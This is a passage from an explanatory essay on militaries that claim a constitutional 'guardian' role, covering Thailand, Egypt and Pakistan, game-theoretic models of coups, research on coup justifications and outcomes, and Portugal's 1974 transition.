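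A prime minister needed 376 votes out of 750. A candidate backed by all the senators therefore needed only 126 of the 500 elected members of the lower house, while a candidate with no senators needed 376.

At the March 2019 election, Thaksin's allies in the Pheu Thai party won the most seats, and Palang Pracharat, a new party formed to support Prayuth, came second. On 5 June Prayuth won the vote for prime minister by 500 to 244. Every senator supported him except the Senate's president, who abstained. He also won the votes of 251 elected members, a bare majority of the lower house. The Senate probably helped him win that majority too, because small parties negotiated with him knowing that his opponents could hardly reach the 376 votes needed.

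In 2023 the senators clearly decided the outcome. Move Forward, a party that wanted to soften the royal defamation law and reduce the army's political power, came first with 151 seats. Its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, formed an eight-party alliance with 312 seats. On 13 July he received 324 votes, 311 from elected members and only 13 from senators. He needed 375, rather than 376, because one senator had resigned. Most of the other senators abstained or stayed away, which had the same effect as voting no. Six days later parliament refused to let him stand again.

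Pheu Thai then left the alliance and joined forces with parties linked to the former junta, including Prayuth's new party. On 22 August its candidate, the property developer Srettha Thavisin, became prime minister with the votes of 152 senators. The drafters had presented the Senate as a way to guide the country through a transition and prevent another deadlock like that of 2014. Instead, the Senate left Thailand without a new government for more than three months and led Pheu Thai, which the army had overthrown twice, to govern with the army's allies.

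### What remained after the Senate's term ended

The Senate lost its vote on the prime minister when the senators' terms ended in May 2024. The lower house alone chose Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn Shinawatra to succeed Srettha in August 2024, and Anutin Charnvirakul, of the conservative Bhumjaithai party, to succeed her in September 2025.

The Constitutional Court created both vacancies by removing a prime minister. It dismissed Srettha for appointing a minister with a criminal conviction, a week after dissolving Move Forward. It dismissed Paetongtarn over a leaked phone call with Cambodia's former leader in which she described a Thai army commander as an opponent. Nobody has shown that the army ordered these rulings. But the junta's legislature or its Senate had approved most of the judges, who stayed in office after those bodies were gone.

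Thailand's new 200-member Senate took office in July 2024. Candidates from twenty occupational and social groups chose its members by voting for one another. The Senate has no vote on the prime minister, but it approves Constitutional Court judges, and constitutional amendments need the support of at least a third of its members.

On 8 February 2026 Thais voted on whether the country should have a new constitution, and yes votes outnumbered no votes by nearly two to one. The result did not change any law. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2025 that voters must also approve the method of drafting and the finished text, and that they could not elect the drafters directly. Bhumjaithai won the general election held the same day. Pongsudhirak, in *Thailand’s Royalist Right Turn*, expects the party to serve establishment interests for a full four-year term, though he thinks a backlash is possible.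 Many voters seem to have wanted both a conservative government and a new constitution, but that government may be slow to deliver one.

### Who promotes Thai generals

The Thai army's most durable reserved power is its control of promotions under the Defence Act of 2008, which is older than the 2017 constitution. The promotions committee consists of the defence minister, any deputy minister, the ministry's top official and the four most senior commanders, so ministers have at most two of the seven votes. The rule had a reasonable purpose, since Thaksin had made his cousin army chief, but it stops an elected government from making good appointments as well as bad ones.

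The political scientist Paul Chambers (2024) noted that the October 2024 reshuffle of military promotions was the first in eleven years that a civilian government had fully overseen. The system still worked the same way in 2026. Commanders and the defence minister, Lieutenant General Adul Boonthamcharoen, prepared to settle the list in August (Thai PBS, 2026). The king approved it in September, and the Royal Gazette published 805 names (Post Today, 2026).

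Chambers studied the 2026 promotions for the Singapore research institute ISEAS and found the armed forces "highly autonomous from elected officials". Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026) reproduces the main findings. The army chief, General Pana Klaeoplodtuk, attended the school that prepares boys for the military academies, and his classmates from there increasingly fill the top posts. Members of the same group also hold two civilian posts, leading the defence ministry and the National Security Council. Promotions therefore remain political, even though politicians are kept away from them. Thaksin also promoted his old classmates, but voters could remove him. Pana has to retire in September 2027, which Chambers expects to be the next turning point.

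Studying the Thai army can be risky. In April 2025 the authorities charged Chambers with royal defamation after the army complained. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he returned to the United States. Prachatai reports that he expects the military to become even more independent under Anutin.

Fulcrum's *Thai-Cambodian Crisis Has Given the Thai Military a Boost* offers a stricter test of civilian control. Civilians must have uncontested power in five areas: choosing political leaders, public policy, internal security, national defence and the organisation of the armed forces. Thai civilians have regained much of the first two since 2023. On defence, Fulcrum's *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism* judges that elected governments remain too weak to exert authority over the military. Anutin's government has mostly avoided a quarrel with the generals. Fulcrum's *Thailand's Defence Budget*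 describes it as increasingly willing to accommodate them on spending, even during austerity, although the border conflict with Cambodia gave it other reasons to buy weapons.

### Egypt writes a guardian clause

In April 2019, Egypt amended its constitution to give the army a guardian role, six years after Turkey removed its own army's guardian role from law. Article 200 had charged the armed forces with protecting the country, its security and its territory. In Hassan's (2019) translation, in *New Political Struggles for Egypt’s Military*, the amended article also requires them to "preserve the constitution and democracy" and to protect the basic principles of the state, its "civil nature" and people's rights and freedoms. In Egyptian politics, a "civil" state usually means one not run by clerics or Islamist parties, though it can also mean one not run by soldiers.

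The clause was one of several amendments that mainly served President Sisi. TIMEP (2019), a research group in Washington, explains that the amendments lengthened his current term from four years to six and let him run once more, so he could stay in office until 2030. They also let him choose the head of the Supreme Constitutional Court and the chief prosecutor. Military courts could now try civilians for any attack on military sites or personnel, where the old text had required a "direct" attack.

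Parliament approved the package with 531 votes on 16 April, and voting in Egypt began four days later. Officials announced that 89 per cent had voted yes on a turnout of 44 per cent. Opponents had little chance to make their case. A judge banned a protest outside parliament, and the authorities blocked a website that was collecting signatures against the amendments. TIMEP reports that when the campaign moved to new addresses, they blocked the server, which also cut off more than 34,000 unrelated sites.

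Article 234 of Egypt's 2014 constitution required the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the body of senior officers that governed the country after Mubarak, to approve the choice of defence minister for two presidential terms. The 2019 amendments removed the time limit. Under another article, the minister must be an officer and is also the army's commander-in-chief. A future civilian president would therefore have to choose a general whom the other generals accepted.

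### Does the army now interpret Egypt's constitution?

Bahey Eldin Hassan, who directs the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies, argues that Article 200 implicitly lets the army replace the Supreme Constitutional Court's reading of the constitution with its own. Commanders could decide that an election result threatened democracy or the civil state, terms that Egyptian law doesn't clearly define. He adds that the defence minister could act without waiting for the president, so the army could even use the clause against Sisi.

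The wording of Article 200 does not go that far. It does not mention courts, elections or removing anyone from office. The president remains supreme commander, and TIMEP notes that the constitution still gives the Supreme Constitutional Court the sole right to decide whether laws are constitutional. A lawyer could therefore read Article 200 as a duty to act on lawful orders, just as lawyers could read Turkey's Article 35. But Turkish generals did not wait for a court to settle what Article 35 meant, and Egypt's court would be even less likely to contradict the army and the president together, now that the president picks its head.

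The amendment's supporters in parliament argued that the army had saved the civil state from the Muslim Brotherhood in 2013, and that the constitution should recognise this role. The speaker, Ali Abdel Aal, denied that the changes would create a military state. The supporters were right that the clause described existing practice, since the army had already removed two presidents without it. But then it is hard to see why the army needed the clause, unless the supporters wanted to make the next intervention easier to justify.

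Hassan finds a precedent in the constitution of 1964, which required the army to protect the "socialist gains" of the people's struggle. This strengthened the army's commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, in his rivalry with President Nasser. Officers then ran a committee that targeted large landowners and abused civilians, and Nasser regained control only after Israel defeated the army in 1967. The comparison suggests that officers can use a guardian clause against rivals within a military regime as well as against elected civilians. Sisi has acted as if he saw this danger, replacing the defence minister, the chief of staff and the heads of two intelligence services within fifteen months in 2017 and 2018. A former chief of staff who tried to run against him for president went to prison.

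The army is not publicly known to have used Article 200 against a president, a parliament or a court since 2019. Sisi won a third term in December 2023 and has faced no serious challenge, so the clause has not had a real test. The first could come in 2030, when Sisi must leave office unless the constitution changes again.

Two other laws have extended the army's reach in the meantime, without requiring anyone to declare that the constitution was in danger. Since 2020 serving and retired officers have needed the Supreme Council's permission to stand for election, so the generals decide which of their former colleagues may run for president. A law of January 2024 gave soldiers permanent powers to guard public facilities alongside the police, and sent people accused of attacking those facilities to military courts.

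### Pakistan's field marshal

Pakistan's treason clause and its ban on judges approving coups do not apply to a constitutional amendment that parliament passes by the proper procedure. The army's supporters passed such an amendment in November 2025.

General Asim Munir had been army chief since 2022. In May 2025, after four days of fighting with India, the government promoted him to field marshal, a five-star rank that only Ayub Khan had held before. The cabinet approved the 27th Amendment on 8 November, the Senate passed it two days later, and it became law on 13 November. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's coalition had the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house partly because judges had ruled in June that the party of jailed former prime minister Imran Khan could not have a share of the seats reserved for women and minorities.

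The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, published in The Gazette of Pakistan, makes several changes to Article 243, which covers command of the armed forces.

- The army chief is automatically also Chief of Defence Forces. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which officers from the navy or air force could hold.
- The prime minister appoints the commander of the nuclear forces on the army chief's recommendation, and must choose someone from the army.
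- An officer with a five-star rank keeps the rank, its privileges and the uniform for life.
- Such officers, "being national heroes", can lose office only by the procedure for impeaching a president. This takes a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together, on the ground of incapacity, gross misconduct or violating the constitution.
- They have the same immunity as the president, which the amendment also extended. No court may begin or continue criminal proceedings against them for life.

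Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) notes that a simple majority can remove a prime minister. It describes the two-thirds rule as protecting the Chief of Defence Forces, but the Gazette text attaches the rule to the five-star rank. A successor who remained an ordinary general would have neither this protection nor the immunity. The amendment therefore protects Munir, and anyone a later government promotes to that rank, more than it protects the office.

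JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) reports that the immunity covers both civil and criminal cases, but the published text bars only criminal ones for life. Under the text, a former president loses the immunity while holding another public office. It is unclear whether this exception also applies to a field marshal who leaves the army and enters politics, because one could argue that a field marshal never ceases to be one.

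The amendment added the new constitutional court to the list of courts that may not validate high treason. Oddly, a field marshal who seized power would still be immune from trial, even though no judge could lawfully approve the coup. Musharraf, a four-star general, had no such immunity in 2019, when a court sentenced him to death.

The next day, a second law, the Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), restarted Munir's term as army chief from the date of his appointment to the new post. Business Recorder (2025) reports that the term is five years, so he can stay until late 2030, after the general election due in 2029. The law also barred every court from questioning the appointment of the nuclear commander "on any ground whatsoever".

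### A new court above the Supreme Court

The 27th Amendment also moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court, which had sometimes obstructed generals, to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose decisions bind the Supreme Court. The president appointed the new court's first chief justice and other first judges on the prime minister's advice, and the prime minister consulted the chief justice before advising on the other judges. A commission chooses later judges, and Chatham House notes that judges are a minority on it.

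Judges cannot easily refuse to take part. A Supreme Court judge who turns down a seat on the new court must retire, and a High Court judge who refuses a transfer to another province can lose office. Zia and Musharraf removed reluctant judges by demanding new oaths. The amendment gives a civilian government a lawful way to do something similar.

The amendment also bars courts from reviewing it. The constitution had banned courts from questioning amendments since Zia's time, but in 2015 most of the Supreme Court's judges held that they could still strike down an amendment that destroyed the constitution's main features. The new wording applies the ban despite "any judgment of any court". Two senior Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned at once, calling the amendment "a grave assault on the constitution".

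The government had a better case for the court than for the immunity. Many democracies have a separate constitutional court, and political disputes had taken up much of the Supreme Court's time while ordinary appeals waited. Benazir Bhutto and Shehbaz Sharif's brother Nawaz had proposed a constitutional court in 2006, when both opposed Musharraf. They wanted judges who could stand up to soldiers, but the government picked the new court's first members, so the court may have the opposite effect.

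### The one-day law of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the cabinet, both houses of parliament and the president approved the Defence Forces of Pakistan Act, which set out the powers of the Chief of Defence Forces. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that the government added the bill to the lower house's agenda that day. Aliya Kamran, an opposition member, complained that the opposition had no copies. The law minister replied that the bills were on members' tablets and told them to "learn to make use of technology". The opposition leader, Mahmood Khan Achakzai, asked for two or three days to read the bills. The opposition then walked out, and the house passed the bill and a companion bill on nuclear command.

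The Gazette of Pakistan's three-page *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all the armed forces and makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser. He may retire or discharge anyone in the army, navy or air force, refuse a resignation, or keep an officer on past retirement age. The only exceptions are officers whom the president appoints under the constitution, such as the heads of the navy and air force. The act applies retroactively from 13 November 2025, nine months before parliament saw it.

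One section of the act lets the Chief of Defence Forces issue instructions and orders to carry it out, and another makes instructions and orders under the act prevail over any conflicting law. Read literally, the two sections together let a soldier's order override a statute. The order must serve the purposes of the act and is still subject to the constitution, but those purposes extend to "oversight" of all matters with strategic implications for national security.

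The act leaves the government some formal control. The Chief of Defence Forces is responsible to the government for his command, and the government makes the rules under the act. The president, who normally acts on the prime minister's advice, can resolve conflicts between the act and other laws. How much these powers matter depends on whether a prime minister would dare to use them against a field marshal he cannot dismiss.

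### The government's reasons and the politicians' motives

The government said the changes would help the army, navy and air force fight together. The statement of reasons attached to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Bill to enact the Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) describes the response to India in May 2025 as "a textbook demonstration" of cooperation between the services. APP's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, presented the bill on this basis.

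Modern armies need joint command, and other countries have created similar posts. But if the services cooperated well in May 2025, they did so under the old system, which gives little reason to think Pakistan needed a new one. The government might answer that it wanted to make that success permanent, but a joint commander does not have to be the head of the army, and he can coordinate air strikes without lifelong immunity from prosecution. The UN human rights chief criticised the amendment for weakening the courts and military accountability, and Pakistan dismissed this as baseless.

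The politicians also had something to gain. The amendment that gave Munir lifetime immunity also gave it to President Asif Ali Zardari, who faced corruption allegations in the 1990s. Chatham House mentions reports that Sharif's party agreed only after the army guaranteed that his government would survive. These reports are unconfirmed, but they fit the party's position, since it depended on the army's goodwill and its strongest rival was in prison. Munir was also popular after the fighting with India, which made opposing him risky.

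In *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity* (November 2026), Andreopoulos argues that Munir has departed from the model of Ayub, Zia and Musharraf. They pushed civilian institutions aside, while he has taken a privileged position within them. Andreopoulos thinks this is already proving more stable, and that it spares Pakistan the isolation that has followed coups. A year is too short to judge how stable it is, but unlike every earlier general, Munir doesn't need a court to excuse him or have to promise to leave.

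### Who appoints, removes and prosecutes

The three arrangements reserve different decisions for soldiers.

| Country | Who appoints commanders | Who can remove them | Who can prosecute them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | A committee with a military majority, then the king | The same committee, through the yearly transfers | Military courts for most offences by serving soldiers; the constitution keeps the amnesty for the 2014 coup |
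| Egypt | The president, but the Supreme Council must approve the defence minister | The president, though the council can reject a new minister | Military courts; nobody without the council's permission for senior officers' acts between July 2013 and January 2016 |
| Pakistan | The president on the prime minister's advice; the army chief recommends the nuclear commander | For a field marshal, two thirds of parliament; for most other officers, the Chief of Defence Forces | For a field marshal, no criminal court during his lifetime |

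Civilians have the least influence over appointments in Thailand. *Thailand's Military*, the Harvard Asia Center's announcement of a talk by Chambers, describes an army that has legal impunity and is not accountable to elected officials. But the army's power belongs to a group of commanders who retire at 60, so no single general can keep it for long.

Egypt's rules divide power between the president and the generals. The division hardly matters while Sisi is president, because he chooses the commanders who sit on the Supreme Council. But a civilian successor would inherit a council of Sisi's generals and could not appoint a defence minister without its approval. A 2018 law provides the protection from prosecution, which covers the period of the Rabaa killings.

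Pakistan's prime minister still chooses the army chief, which a Thai prime minister cannot do, but can no longer dismiss him alone. Nawaz Sharif had the legal right to dismiss Musharraf in 1999, although he lost his government within hours of trying. Shehbaz Sharif would need the votes of two thirds of parliament to dismiss Munir.

The arrangements also differ in how civilians could undo them. Egypt would need a vote in parliament and a referendum, and Pakistan would need a two-thirds majority in each house. Thailand's promotions committee rests on an ordinary law, which parliament could change by a simple majority. A Pheu Thai member proposed changing it in December 2024. The bill would have given the cabinet a say over generals' appointments and let the prime minister suspend officers suspected of planning a coup. Anutin's party, then a coalition partner, opposed the bill, and its sponsor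 withdrew it within days.

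## Why guardians turn on those they guard: models and evidence

In 1996 Feaver treated the control of armies as a case of a common problem, getting an agent to do what its employer wants, made harder because the agent has guns. Economists and political scientists have since built mathematical models of when soldiers rebel. In most of these models, officers are self-interested and have no special duty to the nation, so the models give a baseline for judging how much the guardian role adds to the risk of rebellion.

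### Promises that rulers cannot keep

High pay can buy an army's loyalty only if soldiers believe the pay will continue. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study rulers who know that a bigger army makes a later coup more likely to succeed. In their model, when social groups fight hard over public money, soldiers can't believe any promise of future pay, so the ruler does better to keep the army small. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that these rulers always shrink the army in time, so the model cannot explain why coups happen.

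Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, explain coups with a model in which a rich elite governs a poorer majority and fears that a democracy would tax it to pay for public services. The elite can either allow democracy or build an army to prevent it. If it builds an army, it can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and risk a coup.

If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits an army it does not need for repressing the majority, so everyone expects it to cut soldiers' numbers and pay as soon as it can. The government can raise pay today, but it cannot commit to keep paying once the army is too weak to punish a broken promise. If today's pay does not make up for what the soldiers expect to lose, they stage a coup while they are still strong enough.

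On this account, a foreign enemy can help a new democracy, because voters who need the army for defence have a reason to keep paying it. Oil and other natural resources make a democracy less safe, because they give soldiers more to seize. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and stayed democratic, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where elites built armies to repress the poor and the armies later took power for themselves.

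McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is so hard to keep. No government can disband an army overnight, so the threat of a coup should give the government a reason to keep paying. But a government can weaken an army one step at a time, as Turkey's did after 2001, and each step makes the next one safer for the government. Officers who foresee this have a reason to resist the first step.

Reserved powers can avoid the problem, because generals who choose their own successors do not have to trust a politician's promise. But a written guarantee may not be enough. Egypt's constitution of December 2012 protected the army's main interests, and the army still removed Morsi about seven months later. Perhaps the generals doubted that his party would honour it, though they may have had other reasons.

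Nordlinger, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, thought that the great majority of coups were motivated at least partly by the army's own interests. That is probably true, but "partly" allows for almost any mixture of motives, including a sincere belief that the country was in danger.

### A general's choice

A general who overthrows the government also takes on its enemies. The soldiers who seized power in Mali in March 2012, for example, still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion in the north. McMahon and Slantchev start from this point, which the usual statement of the problem leaves out.

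In their model, a ruler picks a general and gives him resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and afterwards whoever is in charge has to face an outside threat. "Outside" means outside the government, so the threat can be a foreign army or a domestic uprising. The model uses four quantities:

- x is the general's strength, his competence multiplied by his resources.
- T is the strength of the threat, on a scale where the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1.
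- b is what the general gets from the existing order, where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country himself.
- c is what a coup costs him, whether it succeeds or fails.

Each fight is a lottery weighted by strength. The general beats the ruler's guards with probability x/(x + 1) and the outside threat with probability x/(x + T). If he stays loyal, he keeps b as long as he defeats the threat, so loyalty is worth

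b · x/(x + T).

If he attempts a coup, he has to win twice to get the prize of 1, and he pays c in any case, so the coup is worth

[x/(x + 1)] · [x/(x + T)] − c.

He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (x + T) gives

b·x ≥ x²/(x + 1) − c(x + T),

and solving for T gives the condition

T ≥ T* = (x/c) · [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)].

T* is the smallest threat that keeps the general loyal. If T* is zero or negative, he is loyal at any level of threat. The table shows T* for a general who gets b = 0.4 from the existing order.

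| General's strength (x) | Chance of beating the ruler's guards | T* if a coup costs 0.1 | T* if a coup costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 (always loyal) | Always loyal |
| 2 | 67% | 3.3 | Always loyal |
| 4 | 80% | 12 | 1.3 |

The general with a strength of 2 and a coup cost of 0.1 rebels when the threat is 1, because a coup is worth about 0.34 to him and loyalty about 0.27. When the threat is 8, he stays loyal, because loyalty is worth 0.08 and a coup only about 0.03, since he would probably lose the country soon after seizing it. A more dangerous enemy makes everyone's prospects worse, but it reduces the value of a coup more than the value of loyalty.

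Raising b, the general's payoff from the existing order, also helps keep him loyal. If b is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the same general stays loyal at any level of threat. This is one reason to choose generals from groups that already do well under the regime. The pensions and investments of Turkey's OYAK fund may have helped civilian governments in the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues in effect add that b can fall, and that officers act when they expect it to.

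In this model, loyalty is a decision rather than a character trait, so rulers who look for a loyal man may be looking for the wrong thing. Bhutto promoted Zia over more senior generals, Sharif did the same with Musharraf, and Morsi chose Sisi. Each general overthrew the man who had appointed him.

### When the general knows more than the ruler

In the model, no coup happens if both sides know how large the threat is. The ruler works out how strong the general can safely be and makes him no stronger. The country's army may then be too weak, but it won't overthrow the ruler.

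Coups arise when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler has to guess. Suppose the threat is either 1 or 4, with b = 0.4 and c = 0.1 as before. The general stays loyal only if his strength is at most about 1.35 when the threat is 1, or about 2.17 when it is 4.

A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small will limit the general's strength to 1.35. The general is then loyal whether the threat is small or large, but if it turns out to be 4, he has only a 25 per cent chance of defeating it, compared with 35 per cent at a strength of 2.17. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is large will allow a strength close to 2.17. If the threat is really 1, the general has more power than the threat requires, and he attempts a coup.

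The expertise that makes officers useful also gives them an advantage over the ruler. The ruler cannot rely on a general to say how serious a threat is, since a general who wants more resources has a reason to exaggerate. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than their severity, causes coups.

The evidence fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, but it is indirect. Researchers have found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when rulers and generals can both see the danger. But armies at war also have less opportunity to march on the capital, and nobody has a good measure of how far rulers and generals disagree about a threat.

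McMahon and Slantchev also traced what happened to the 27 men in Saddam Hussein's high command at the end of the Iran-Iraq war. At least 19 kept their posts or were promoted in the next few years, which suggests that he did not purge able generals as soon as the danger passed. This evidence covers only one ruler and one army, and the fate of four of the 27 is unknown.

### Armies that stand aside

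A general can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him against an uprising. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators have less to fear from a competent army's coups than from its ability to survive the regime's fall. If a mass movement overthrows the regime, the new government will probably still need a competent army, so the army's officers have little reason to fire on crowds to save the old ruler.

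This weakens McMahon and Slantchev's reassuring result that a strong outside threat keeps a general loyal to the ruler. In their model, the general loses everything unless he defeats the threat. In Paine's model, officers can make a deal with the threat instead. Only a radical movement that would destroy the whole elite, officers included, makes a competent army fight for the regime.

Egypt in February 2011 is close to Paine's description. The generals refused to fire on the protesters, let Mubarak fall and kept their own institution intact. At that time, the generals expected to coexist with the Muslim Brotherhood, among other movements. By July 2013 they seem to have regarded it as a danger to themselves.

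### When the ruler is the threat

All of these models leave out a guardian military's central claim, that the danger comes from the ruler. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the threat remains after a coup, which deters the military from staging one. A guardian believes, or at least claims, that removing the government will remove the danger.

Their model gives a different result if it is changed slightly so that a successful coup ends the threat. The general then has to win only once, so a coup is worth x/(x + 1) − c however large the threat was. Loyalty is still worth b · x/(x + T), which falls as the threat grows, so a larger threat now makes a coup more attractive.

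With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, a general with a strength of 1 never rebels in the original model. After the change, a coup is worth 0.4 to him and loyalty is worth 0.4/(1 + T), so he rebels whenever the threat, T, is above zero. At T = 3, for example, loyalty is worth 0.1.

Coup makers nearly always publicly describe the danger as grave. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a general facing a grave danger would stay loyal, so coup makers who say this are either exaggerating or think the coup itself will end the danger. Turkey's generals could point to a fall in killings that began almost immediately after their 1980 coup. Thailand's generals promised in 2006 to end the country's divisions but failed to.

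The general's information advantage also becomes harder to correct. A ruler who doubts a general's report of enemy tanks can send someone else to count them. But a general's claim that the ruler is about to destroy the republic is a prediction, and a successful coup prevents anyone from checking it.

### How coup makers explain themselves

Officers' justifications for coups seem to change with the audience, which is evidence against the guardian role being a fixed belief that drives them to act. In *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019) collected the justifications given for every successful coup worldwide from 1975 to 2014. Coup makers began to cite democracy after the Cold War and had largely stopped needing to by the late 2000s. Yukawa and colleagues link both changes to the rise and decline of international opposition to coups.

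*Coups and framing* (2020), by the same researchers, describes how officers after the Cold War more often denied that they had carried out a coup or set up a military government, and more often claimed that their actions were democratic. Musharraf's refusal to use the words "martial law" in 1999 fits this pattern.

Promising to leave soon also seems to help officers who take power. Yukawa, Fujita, Hidaka and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, tested whether such promises reduce protests at home and hostile reactions abroad, and found support for this only in the post-Cold War period. If the promises calm people whether or not the officers mean them, officers who plan to stay have as much reason to make them as those who plan to leave.

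This suggests that coup makers choose their words for an audience, but it does not prove that they are insincere. An officer may believe he is saving the country and still consider which explanation Washington is most likely to accept.

### Do coups lead to democracy?

Guardians usually promise to restore or repair democracy, and that promise can be tested against what happens after coups. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) presents data on 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. It separates coups by "elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership, from coups by "combat officers", who did not. Elite officers succeeded in 76 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent.

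How Albrecht and colleagues classify a coup depends on more than its leader's rank. They class Egypt's 1952 coup as a combat officers' coup and Nasser's 1954 move against Naguib as an elite coup. Nasser was a colonel both times, but by 1954 he belonged to the junta.

They examined 4,009 country-years of authoritarian rule, which included 116 transitions to democracy. A combat officers' coup in the same year or the two years before raised the chance of a transition to democracy by about 105 per cent, while elite coups had no statistically significant effect. A combat officers' coup also made it about seven times as likely that one dictatorship would replace another, and an elite coup made it more than ten times as likely.

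Transitions occurred in about 3 per cent of the years, so doubling the chance still leaves it low. The estimate for elite coups was also positive, and the gap between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so they don't show that only outsiders' coups help. Part of the sevenfold and tenfold increases follows from the definitions, because a successful coup that installs new rulers is often itself a change of dictatorship. The sample also covers only authoritarian regimes, whereas many of the guardian coups in Turkey, Thailand and Pakistan overthrew elected governments and could at best restore the democracy they had ended.

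Earlier research had reached conflicting results. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a lasting ruler, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attributed much of this change to foreign pressure. But Albrecht and colleagues cite Oisín Tansey's argument that coup makers may hold elections to satisfy foreign governments and then return as elected strongmen, roughly as Sisi did. They also cite Nancy Bermeo's finding that "promissory coups", whose leaders promise to defend democracy, rarely lead to it. Koehler and Albrecht found in separate work that coups set off by popular uprisings are less likely than others to bring democracy, which weakens the case of officers who cite the crowds as their mandate.

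Even the number of coups depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups, about twice as many as Albrecht and colleagues count, partly because it includes takeovers that soldiers did not lead.

### Varol's "democratic coup"

In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012), the legal scholar Ozan Varol argued that a few coups deserve to be called democratic. Such a coup must be against an authoritarian regime that has refused to give way to lasting popular opposition, and the army must act in order to remove that regime. The army must also be widely respected, usually because it drafts men from the whole society. It must then promptly hold free and fair elections and hand power to the winners. Varol's three cases are Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011.

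Varol thinks such armies are self-interested and expects them to write their own preferences into the new constitution. Officers can do this by controlling the constitution-making process, putting particular rules into the text, or creating institutions to restrain later governments, such as Turkey's National Security Council. David Landau, another law professor, replied on the blog Opinio Juris that the simple assumption of self-interest explained a good deal about three otherwise very different countries.

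Roth (2012), in *A Commentary on Ozan Varol’s “The Democratic Coup d’Etat”*, welcomed Varol's article for judging a change of government by its substance instead of its form. He sided with Varol against Richard Albert, who had argued that coups are undemocratic by nature. Albert's position is defensible, because even a coup that ends well lets a few armed people decide for everyone else, and nobody can vote against them while they hold power.

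Varol's cases also vary in strength. Menderes had won three elections and another was due by 1961, so the main dispute is whether Turkey had an authoritarian regime at all in 1960. Egypt met the test in June 2012, when the generals handed the presidency to an elected civilian, but they had just cut his powers and they removed him a year later.

Varol (2013) did not extend his approval to that second coup, as the title *Egypt’s Non-Democratic Coup d’Etat* makes clear. On Opinio Juris, he argued that Morsi's removal was probably a coup even under an alternative definition of the term, because the interim president cited the army's takeover statement as the source of his own authority. Morsi had won a free election, so his removal is hard to fit to a definition that requires an authoritarian target.

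Global Americans' *Putting lipstick on a pig* complains more broadly that both armies and civilian oppositions now present illegal removals as ways of correcting autocratic governments. Varol's definition is strict enough to exclude most of these. Historians can use it to classify coups, but it depends on free elections and a handover of power, which come after the coup. Citizens deciding whether to support a coup have only the officers' promises to go on.

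### Why Portugal's officers left power

Portugal is Varol's strongest case. On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, made up mostly of captains and majors, overthrew a dictatorship more than four decades old. The officers were tired of thirteen years of war in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, and angry about a decree that let former conscripts overtake career officers in seniority. Their professional grievances thus came before their democratic programme.

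They left slowly and with some disagreement. The movement promised to elect a constituent assembly within a year, and held the vote on the first anniversary of the coup. By then its radical wing wanted a socialist revolution and had encouraged people to cast blank ballots, but only about 7 per cent were blank or spoiled. The Socialists came first with about 38 per cent and the Communists won about 12 per cent, which made it hard for radical officers to claim to speak for the people.

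On 25 November 1975 left-wing Portuguese paratroopers seized several air bases, and moderate officers under Colonel António Ramalho Eanes defeated them. The moderates wanted to restore discipline, and saw that this would be hard while army units argued about the country's future. The end of the colonial wars had also removed the grievance that brought the officers into politics. Western European governments supported the moderate parties and offered Portugal the prospect of joining the European Community.

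The army still kept a guardian role under Portugal's 1976 constitution, which called the Armed Forces Movement a guarantor of the country's democratic gains. A Council of the Revolution, composed of officers, could judge whether laws were constitutional and make laws about the armed forces. But the constitution let the parliament elected in 1980 revise this arrangement. In 1982 the Socialists and the parties to their right used the required two-thirds majority to abolish the council and give constitutional review to a court, and the officers accepted the change.

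A general theory of why soldiers give up power explains only part of this. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* summarises an argument by the political scientist Alexandre Debs. A military dictator is good at using force and cannot convincingly promise never to use it again, so whoever replaces him has a reason to get rid of him for good. He therefore has reason to prefer a democratic successor, who depends less on force. Portugal's moderates had a safer way out than most, because they had never set up a personal dictatorship and one of their own, Eanes, won the 1976 presidential election.

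In Portugal, as in Turkey in 1961, the faction that wanted elections defeated the faction that did not. Portugal's civilians then removed the officers' reserved powers within eight years of the coup, while Turkey's took more than fifty.

### Guardian clauses without coups

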